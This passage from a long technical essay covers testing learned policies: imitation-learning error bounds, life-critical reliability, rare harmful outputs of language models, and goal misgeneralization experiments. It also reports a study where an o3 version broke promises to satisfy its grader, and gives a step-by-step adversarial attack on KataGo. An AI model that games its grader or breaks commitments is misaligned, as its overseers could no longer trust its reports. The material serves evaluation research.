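Suppose engineers train the robot to copy a staff member who steers a cart by remote control, and the robot picks the same action 99.9 percent of the time in the states that person visits. The staff member never lets the battery run low while the lift is broken. The robot wrongly waits at a few open doors, its battery runs low, and it reaches the broken lift in a state it has no example of. It is more likely to make another mistake there, and that mistake may lead to a state even less like the ones the staff member visited.

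Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the potential cost grows with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the learner's average error rate in the states the expert visits, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The learner's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most:

T² × ε

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is 10, out of a maximum possible cost of 100. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the bound would be T × ε, or 0.1. The worst case shows why the difference is a hundredfold. Because ε is an average over the 100 steps, all the errors could fall on the first step, where the robot would go wrong in one run out of ten. If it never recovers, each of those runs costs 100, and the average over all runs is 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps and the robot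 still never recovers, the average is about 5.

How much this matters to a reviewer depends on whether the robot chose its own actions during the test. It did in the hospital's 200 runs, so they already include the consequences of its mistakes, and the rule of three applies to them, counting each run as one trial. Another kind of test takes someone else's deliveries and checks the robot's choice at each step. A robot can match 99.9 percent of the choices on that test and still go wrong on a tenth of all steps in use. Failure-free runs of 100 steps also provide little evidence about steps 101 to 1,000 of a longer job. Both shortcuts are tempting with language models that work for hours on a task, because complete runs are expensive.

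Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineers train a policy to copy the expert.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken.
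3. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier examples, train a new policy, and return to step 2.

The training data then include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. Apart from a constant, the guarantee becomes u × T × ε, where ε now measures errors in states the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover from a mistake with at most 3 added to the total cost, the bound in the example is 0.3 instead of 10. If a mistake can be irreparable, as when a robot rolls down a staircase, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

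Ross and colleagues tried this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A controller that learned only from a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of one lap each, a controller trained with DAgger never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a controller that learned only from the expert's play kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its examples never showed what to do right next to an obstacle.

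DAgger adds only states that the policy reaches during its data-collection rounds. If the alarm never sounds in those rounds, alarm states are still missing from the training data. DAgger also requires letting a partly trained policy make mistakes, which is fine in a kart game but in a hospital requires a simulator or an empty corridor.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

When one failure can kill people, the required amount of testing quickly becomes impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, its mean time to failure is 10 hours divided by 10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait, on average, 1,141,550 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they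 would wait 114 years. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, a failure-free demonstration takes three times as long.

Littlewood and Strigini cite one such requirement for civil aircraft, a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting that limit would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 342,000 years on one machine.

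Part of this argument is out of date. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant computer, but copies of a program are now cheap. A million of them would cut the wait for a first failure in their example to about 14 months.

They also considered tests that run faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait with one copy is 1.32 years. Flight control tests can't be sped up this way, because the system already handles ten inputs a second. For any system, someone must also decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it. And a million simulated flights are evidence about how the system behaves in the simulator's weather, so C and U now have to cover the differences between simulated and real flight.

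Engineers could instead try combining several moderately reliable programs. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written versions that vote, so that the system fails only if at least two fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, joint failures are extremely rare. But if the versions share a weakness that makes them fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure. Assuming independence, the engineers might then claim that the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

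In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did the calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car's rate is no higher, the cars must drive

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, covers 21.9 million miles a year and would need 12.5 years. (Waymo has since accumulated mileage on this scale, but by carrying passengers, after regulators had already let its cars onto the road.)

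That calculation assumes no deaths, which is the easiest case. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 of them, or driving 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that cars are 20 percent safer than people, with an 80 percent chance that the test detects the difference, takes more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. The rate is harder to estimate for safer cars because there are fewer deaths to count. Injuries are common enough to be practical to test for. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months, would show a rate no worse than the human one.

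All these totals apply only if the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after a repair, the only way to gain high confidence that it introduced no new fault seems to be another long period of operation without a failure caused by the repair. This is a serious difficulty for learned policies, because retraining adjusts parameters that affect behavior in many states. Retraining the robot to stop for alarms may also change what it does at a closed door.

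### Putting the policy in a chosen state

With a test alarm, the hospital can observe 300 alarm runs in 300 deliveries instead of 300,000. If the robot completes all of them without failure, its failure rate in staged alarms is below about 1 percent. If staged alarms are also like real ones, the hospital can remove alarms from U.

Testers can find faults they did not suspect if they have a list of the inputs. An engineer could feed the robot's network random settings of its five sensors, each on or off with equal probability, and half of the settings would include the alarm. For the robot with 40 conditions and 1.1 trillion states, about 3,100 random settings give a 95 percent chance of triggering any fault that depends on one particular combination of ten conditions, because one setting in 1,024 contains that combination. A fault that depends on 30 conditions would almost certainly go undetected,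 because only about one setting in a billion would trigger it. A written plan is useful in these tests because somebody has to know what the robot should have done.

This works because each sensor reading is meaningful by itself. Random pixels look like static, and random characters don't form a request that any user would make, so with images or text the tester can try only the situations that a person or program comes up with. Testing harder situations is not a reliable substitute for testing more varied ones. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress became too great. A policy that copes with a packed corridor may therefore still fail in an empty one.

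The tester must also reproduce the state faithfully. A test alarm and a real one are identical to a one-bit sensor. In a real fire, a robot with a camera would also see smoke, closing fire doors and people running, so a drill without them tests a different state. Text is easier to reproduce, since a tester can give a language model exactly the characters that a user typed, and OpenAI replays real conversations to make its tests resemble real use. Reproducing the state is harder when the model works through tools, because the tester must then imitate every file and web page the tools would return, and a single detail that reveals the imitation produces a state that occurs only in tests.

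So the objection holds for states that someone has thought of and can reproduce faithfully, a large class that includes most of the hospital's worries. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and scenario tests for cars on similar grounds, though they expect some uncertainty to remain.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers have recently looked for ways to estimate how often language models fail without waiting for the failures. Directly sampling n outputs can only measure failure rates down to roughly 1/n. Wu and Hilton point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that when a behavior is much rarer than that, its observed frequency is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Estimating probabilities that small requires extrapolating from something other than observed failures.

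One approach keeps the input fixed and studies the randomness in the model's answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and showed how much a single answer can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

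The paper uses importance sampling to avoid taking 10,000 samples each time. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, samples from the altered model, and corrects for the change. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. Each time it appears in the altered model's samples, it counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. About 50 of 500 samples would contain it, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 recovers the original 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no such answer 95 percent of the time. In the paper's experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

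The correction works only if the altered model can produce every answer the original can. If the altered model never produces a particular harmful answer, reweighting cannot account for it. Angell and colleagues guard against this by mixing some of the original model into the altered one.

Other groups have estimated the probabilities of even rarer events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered model by changing its weights, and estimates probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in ten million, 95 percent of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, using 128 samples each after training. This check was possible because the paper used events with independently estimated probabilities, on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event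 Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort toward half-finished answers that seem likely to end badly, judging by the model's internal representations. These methods can fail without an obvious sign. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that existing estimators can collapse to zero or be systematically biased for the rarest events.

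A good estimate for one input may tell you little about the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick anyone. Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 28 percent for one rewording of it. The two questions are the same to a human reader, so a reviewer who had tested the first would have felt safe about the second. This is evidence against the assumption that a policy treats neighboring states alike.

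Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate across inputs in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measure the probability, however small, that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. They take the ten highest probabilities, fit a line to them after a logarithmic transformation, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

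The forecasts were fairly good. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten. They tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so the method accounts for an increase in the number of queries but not a change in their distribution. It also assumes that the tail continues smoothly. If one query in a million contained a phrase that switched the model to different behavior, the ten worst of 1,000 ordinary queries would probably show no sign of it.

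*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model's response exceeds a severity threshold. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It generates prompts from a known random process and measures how severe each response is, for instance by its length. It then keeps the prompts with the most severe responses, generates variations on them, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, and a fifth of the final prompts produce responses above the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. As few as 200 evaluations can be enough for an estimate.

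That probability is specific to the random process that generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues built the process from another language model's vocabulary, and their estimates changed substantially when they used a different model's vocabulary. They therefore present their figures as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behavior would occur in use.

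## Experiments in which a well-behaved policy pursued the wrong goal in new situations

A failure rate measures how often a policy goes wrong, but not what it does instead. When the delivery robot meets its first fire alarm, it might lose its competence, switching at random between proceeding and waiting and getting nowhere. Or it might move through the evacuation, waiting when people block the corridor and proceeding when they clear it, and deliver lunch on time. Researchers call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

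"Goal" here describes behavior. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a system misgeneralizes if it could do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra tuning, but its behavior serves some other goal well and the intended one badly. The network doesn't have to want anything or store a goal anywhere.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a numerical test. It compares two explanations of the path a policy took. One is that the policy was pursuing some goal R:

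P(path | agent) = sum over all goals R of P(path | R) × P(R)

One explanation of a policy's path is that it was pursuing a goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule that only reacts to what is in front of it. The path's probability under each explanation is a sum over possible goals or possible rules. If the policy earns little reward and the path is more probable under the goal explanation, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. Langosco and colleagues tried this test on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led straight to the place where the target used to be, it was millions of times more probable under the goal explanation than under the rule explanation. When a path wandered because the starting point had moved, the chance of a goal was only 7 percent by this test. The sums quickly become unmanageable in anything larger, so researchers mostly judge by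 watching what the policy does.

### Why the reward cannot tell two goals apart

In a hypothetical video game, a coin lies at the same spot at the far right of every training level. Reward function R gives 10 points for touching the coin, and R′ gives 10 points for reaching that spot. On every training level, R and R′ give the same points at the same moment. The points are the training program's only information about the goal, so replacing R with R′ and keeping the same random numbers would produce a network with exactly the same parameters.

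Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem more generally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. Their lemma concerns an environment that is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal, where pursuing the other goal would score very badly by the intended standard somewhere outside training. If the training method may produce any policy that is fully capable on the training distributions, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in the new situations.

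The lemma is correct, but like Santos-Grueiro's theorem, it establishes only a possibility. A training method's inductive biases, meaning its tendencies to find some solutions before others, could still favor the intended goal, and only experiments can show whether they do.

The reward function in this problem is correct, since it gives reward only for coins. Amin and Singh's observer could not recover an agent's reward function from its behavior, whereas here the engineers wrote the reward function themselves and still don't know what goal the policy learned from it.

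### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations, the best known of which uses a platform game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they did not see in training. A program generates the levels, which vary widely in difficulty. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and moving enemies to reach a single coin at the far right.

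Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still handled the hazards well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

That paper gives its failure rates only as a chart, but Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and reported exact figures. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. This is weak evidence that the agent had partly learned to go after coins, because a program that chose at random among three rightward moves collected 55.50 percent. A character running to the right often bumps into the coin on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's extra 3.63 points plausibly come from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less. In one level, their agent kept jumping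 against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Shah and colleagues checked this another way by making the coin invisible. Over 1,000 episodes, their agent's average reward hardly changed. (Langosco and colleagues did find slightly fewer misses than they would expect from an agent that could not see the coin, so it may have had some small influence.)

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and moving it in more levels reduced the misses further. One reader of an early version estimated from the chart that the 2 percent had cut failures to about a third. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and it then went after coins anywhere.

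### What a reviewer of the training runs would have seen

The generator that made the original agent's training levels never moved the coin. A reviewer would have watched the agent jump over obstacles, dodge enemies and touch the coin on one new layout after another, and would naturally have described it as collecting coins. Even if the agent had also succeeded on 3,000 new levels from the same generator, that would have put no limit on how often it might fail with the coin elsewhere.

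A written plan for the game would have needed an instruction such as "go to the coin" or "run right until the level ends". A reviewer who read the second instruction could have asked what happens when the coin is somewhere else, even without having seen such a level. A reviewer could still miss the problem if the plan used a vague word, as in "go to the target".

Checking the critic, a second output of these agents that estimates how much reward is still to come, would have helped only partly. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. That is a useful sign that the coin doesn't matter much. But the critic was a poor guide to what the agent would do. When the researchers replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through, the critic's estimate peaked just to the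 left of the wall, yet the agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there. A reviewer who inferred from the critic that the agent's goal was to reach the wall would have predicted that it would stop there.

### Mazes, keys and chests

In another of Langosco and colleagues' environments, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a small region around the corner. Widening this region helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A small amount of variety was therefore not enough in this game, although it was in the similar game CoinRun.

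They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers meant, because nothing in training made "yellow things" a worse reading of the goal than "diagonal lines".

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good approach. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of the keys. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

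### Monsters, a bad guide and a needless question

Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure in a wider range of systems. In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, and when a monster hits a shielded agent, the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and then switch to apples.

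One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. The rules and map were unchanged, but the agent's success at destroying monsters took it into states that training had hardly covered, much as a policy's mistakes can. The failure was partial, since the agent still collected some apples. Training on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include some time without monsters, fixed the problem.

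In a second example, an agent in a 3D world has to visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training, an expert partner sometimes visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing points, even though its inputs included its recent rewards. It scored far worse than a policy acting at random.

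The same world shows why losing competence is often a milder problem than pursuing the wrong goal. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. An agent that does nothing or acts at random in this world usually scores 0 or 1, while one that follows the anti-expert gets a large negative score.

The language-model example involves no reward and no change to the model's parameters. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but given 6 + 2, which has none, it would ask for the value of 6 before answering 8. The prompt included an explicit instruction to give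 the answer once all the variables were known, but all ten examples also fitted the rule "ask at least one question first". Newer models would probably not make this mistake, but the example shows that the confusion can arise from a handful of examples in a prompt.

### Training on the levels a policy handles worst

If a few levels with moved coins can correct the goal, it would help to have a training method that finds such levels by itself. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study one. Let V(π, θ) be the reward that policy π can expect on level θ. The policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy on that level:

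G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Ordinary training tries to maximize average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax expected regret training has an opponent choose the mix, written Λ, to make the average regret as large as possible, and looks for the policy that does best against it:

choose π to minimize [ max over Λ of G(π, Λ) ]

If a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of training levels, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so if it stops within 0.01 points of the best score, it may stop at this policy. Their first theorem shows more generally that if the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one is no larger than the training error, some policy within that error pursues the wrong goal once deployed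 and performs badly on the intended one.

An opponent that maximizes regret would instead give this policy only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, where its regret is close to 1. The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum also scores within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels it meets in deployment. This is because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix.

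The guarantee assumes that the opponent can produce the levels that separate the goals and that the reward is correct in those levels. For the delivery robot, the training simulator needs a fire alarm and a score that penalizes blocking an exit. If the engineers have thought to include both, much of the problem is already solved. The method's advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which of thousands of possible settings will matter. Researchers have run similar searches on finished policies, including Go programs, but this method searches during training.

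Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-worlds. In one, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in a corner. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and they checked whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the dish when the two were apart. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied how many training levels separated the goals, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained with no such levels and with only such levels.

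With ordinary training, about 10 percent of training levels had to separate the goals before agents reliably pursued the right one in the corner and chest environments, and about 1 percent in the dish environment. In the corner environment, every regret-based method succeeded with 1 percent, and some with less. The strongest of these methods made random edits to levels that had produced high regret and calculated the best possible score on each level exactly. It succeeded in all three environments even when only 1 training level in 100,000 separated the goals.

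Training did not always find a policy of the kind the theorem describes. When no training level distinguished the goals, the opponent had none to choose, and the agents learned the wrong one unless the random edits could create such a level. Another problem was estimating the best possible score. Nobody can calculate it outside small puzzles, so practical methods use the highest score any agent has achieved on the level so far. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely reached a high score on levels with many keys and few chests, so the method underestimated how much they could improve and stopped choosing the levels they most needed. The editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

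Armstrong and colleagues used a different method that needs no reward on the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm used images from 50 levels with moved coins to produce two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. A person can choose between them by looking at one picture of each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.70 percent of the coins. An agent that tried to satisfy both goals, with no human choosing between them, collected 65.42 percent. The method takes little human effort, but it requires images of the new situation, so someone must already have encountered that situation.

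### Which goal a policy acquires

A reviewer would benefit greatly if a policy's training history predicted which goal it learns. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had only this stage of training, and the other 96 had a second stage with a new goal, which sometimes shared a color or shape with the first.

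Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Some of the objects had a color or shape that none of the agents had met. Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose, so its choices could have been a jumble. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, with

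P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. The agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between.

An agent's choices in some new mazes predicted its choices in others very well, which is good evidence against the strong view that behavior in visited states is no evidence about the rest. But those predictions relied on testing the agent in new mazes. A log of its training runs would have shown only that it reached its goal.

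The shape of a training goal usually affected the agent's preferences more than the color did, and crosses had the strongest effect. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature, so reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's preferences.

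A review of only the latest stage of training can miss goals that an agent learned earlier and still has. Suppose an agent first learns to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses. In the second stage, it encounters only red crosses and reaches them every time. A reviewer who sees only the record of that stage has no sign that the agent might also head for a diamond if one appeared.

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training stages alone. It uses ten numbers to represent each agent, whose network has 4.8 million parameters, and simulates how training would change those numbers. For this model, they added 190 agents that had also trained with irrelevant objects in some of their mazes. Even when fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model predicted the preferences of two-stage agents well. A simpler version that ignored the order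 of the stages did almost as well, so the order does affect preferences but explains only a small part of the differences.

Such a model could eventually give a reviewer the evidence from outside the record that the reply from generalization needs. So far it covers one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with one training run for each sequence of goals. The finding about shape also differs from the result for Langosco and colleagues' agent, which preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The two results are compatible because the objects and networks differed, but a reviewer who had read only one of these papers could easily have predicted the wrong choice in the other.

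### How far the results carry

These experiments show that a policy can behave well throughout training and then competently pursue the wrong goal. They also give good evidence that more varied training reduces the problem. They give almost no information about how often policies do this elsewhere, because the researchers mostly built environments in which two goals coincided. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about many of their examples. They suggest that a better experiment would change features that stayed fixed during training and count how many of the changes lead to a wrong goal.

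The published examples are the successes from a longer list of attempts. One of the researchers later recalled how much work the examples had taken. Another team had already trained the agent that followed the anti-expert and noticed its behavior, and the arithmetic prompt worked immediately. Monster Gridworld needed a lot of adjustment. At first the agent ran away from the monsters, so the designers made them faster. Other ideas never worked well enough to publish. For example, the team expected a language model that summarized news articles to invent facts when it summarized essays. It sometimes did, but mostly it behaved oddly, with no clear sign that it was competently pursuing a goal.

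Natural cases can also be hard to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and applied that goal to a harmful one. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded such advice, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues asked one of the people who built the model and still consider the case unclear. Four years after the coin experiment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to illustrate goal misgeneralization, which suggests that clear examples from ordinary use remain scarce.

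In recent language models, the goals of scoring well and serving the developers' aims can coincide without anyone arranging it. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model pursuing either goal acts the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two goals. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, then trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that made them choose between finishing the work and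 keeping an explicit promise.

The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's behavior depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The documents probably had side effects, since both sets made the early version break fewer promises than it had before reading any. Both were unreleased versions of one model, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

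If the result holds more widely, it limits what varied training can do. Moving the coin works because going right then brings no reward. But no training level can give less reward for doing what the grader scores highly, because the grader's score is the reward. Minimax regret training has the same problem because it calculates regret from that reward. To separate pursuit of the grader's score from pursuit of the intended goal, developers need situations in which the grader is absent or mistaken, but in those situations the reward is missing or wrong.

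## What searching for failures found in superhuman Go programs

The coin experiment worked because the researchers already suspected that the coin's position mattered. When nobody knows which condition to change, engineers can train a second program to look for it. They reward this program whenever the first one fails, so the second program learns which actions lead to those failures.

By the rule of three, a tester who samples games at random needs about three million of them to be fairly sure of seeing a fault that ruins one game in a million. An opponent that has learned to steer towards the fault can reach it in nearly every game, but its success rate does not measure how often the fault would occur by chance.

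### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched for failures in KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

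KataGo learned by playing against itself. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on 56.6 million games, which would have taken one V100 graphics processor at least 43 years. Before each move, KataGo also examines possible continuations, and it plays better the more positions it examines. Without this search it is about as strong as a weak professional, and beyond about 128 positions per move it is stronger than any human. Professionals and enthusiasts had practiced with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they found.

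The adversary began as a network with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its parameters. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it first trained against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more look-ahead.

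The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead by inducing it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The researchers then added a written rule that let KataGo pass only when it had no legal move outside its own completely safe territory, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But in some standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, so the best move is to pass, which the rule forbids. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs. A good Go player might have found this flaw by reading the rule.

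### The cyclic attack

With the passing rule in place, Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary, using 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's own training. This one won by capturing a cyclic group, a chain of stones that links back to itself in a ring around some enemy stones. The attack works as follows:

1. The adversary places a small group in an area KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones form a ring.
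3. The adversary loosely surrounds the ring and starts filling its liberties.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring, then loses the whole group.

For most of such a game, KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 percent. Often it collapses only one move before the capture. The passing rule was not the cause, because the adversary did just as well against KataGo without it:

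| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million positions, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is very bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only because it has learned to reach states in which KataGo plays badly. The method is simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 against a KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

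Any one of these games refutes the claim that KataGo can be trusted to win from positions that a weak player could win, and no number of clean games can restore that claim. The games do not refute KataGo's high rating, which is an average over ordinary opponents. A hospital robot has no opponent, so a failure found by search would matter only if ordinary use could lead to it. When users gain from a system's failures, publishing how to cause them can change which states the system visits. Other people soon used cyclic attacks against several leading Go programs.

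### Internal look-ahead and a reviewable plan

KataGo plans before every move, so it may seem odd to group it with policies whose intentions nobody can read. Its look-ahead builds a tree of possible continuations:

1. Starting from the current position, KataGo follows the moves that look best so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
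2. The network estimates who will win from there and which moves are plausible.
3. KataGo averages that estimate into its scores for the positions on the path.
4. After many repetitions, it usually plays the move it has explored most.

The tree has the form "if the opponent plays here, reply there", but KataGo builds it only after a position arises and extends or replaces it on the next turn, so nobody could have approved it before the game. It is also far too large to read. At one position per second, a reviewer would need 116 days to read a tree of 10 million positions for a single move.

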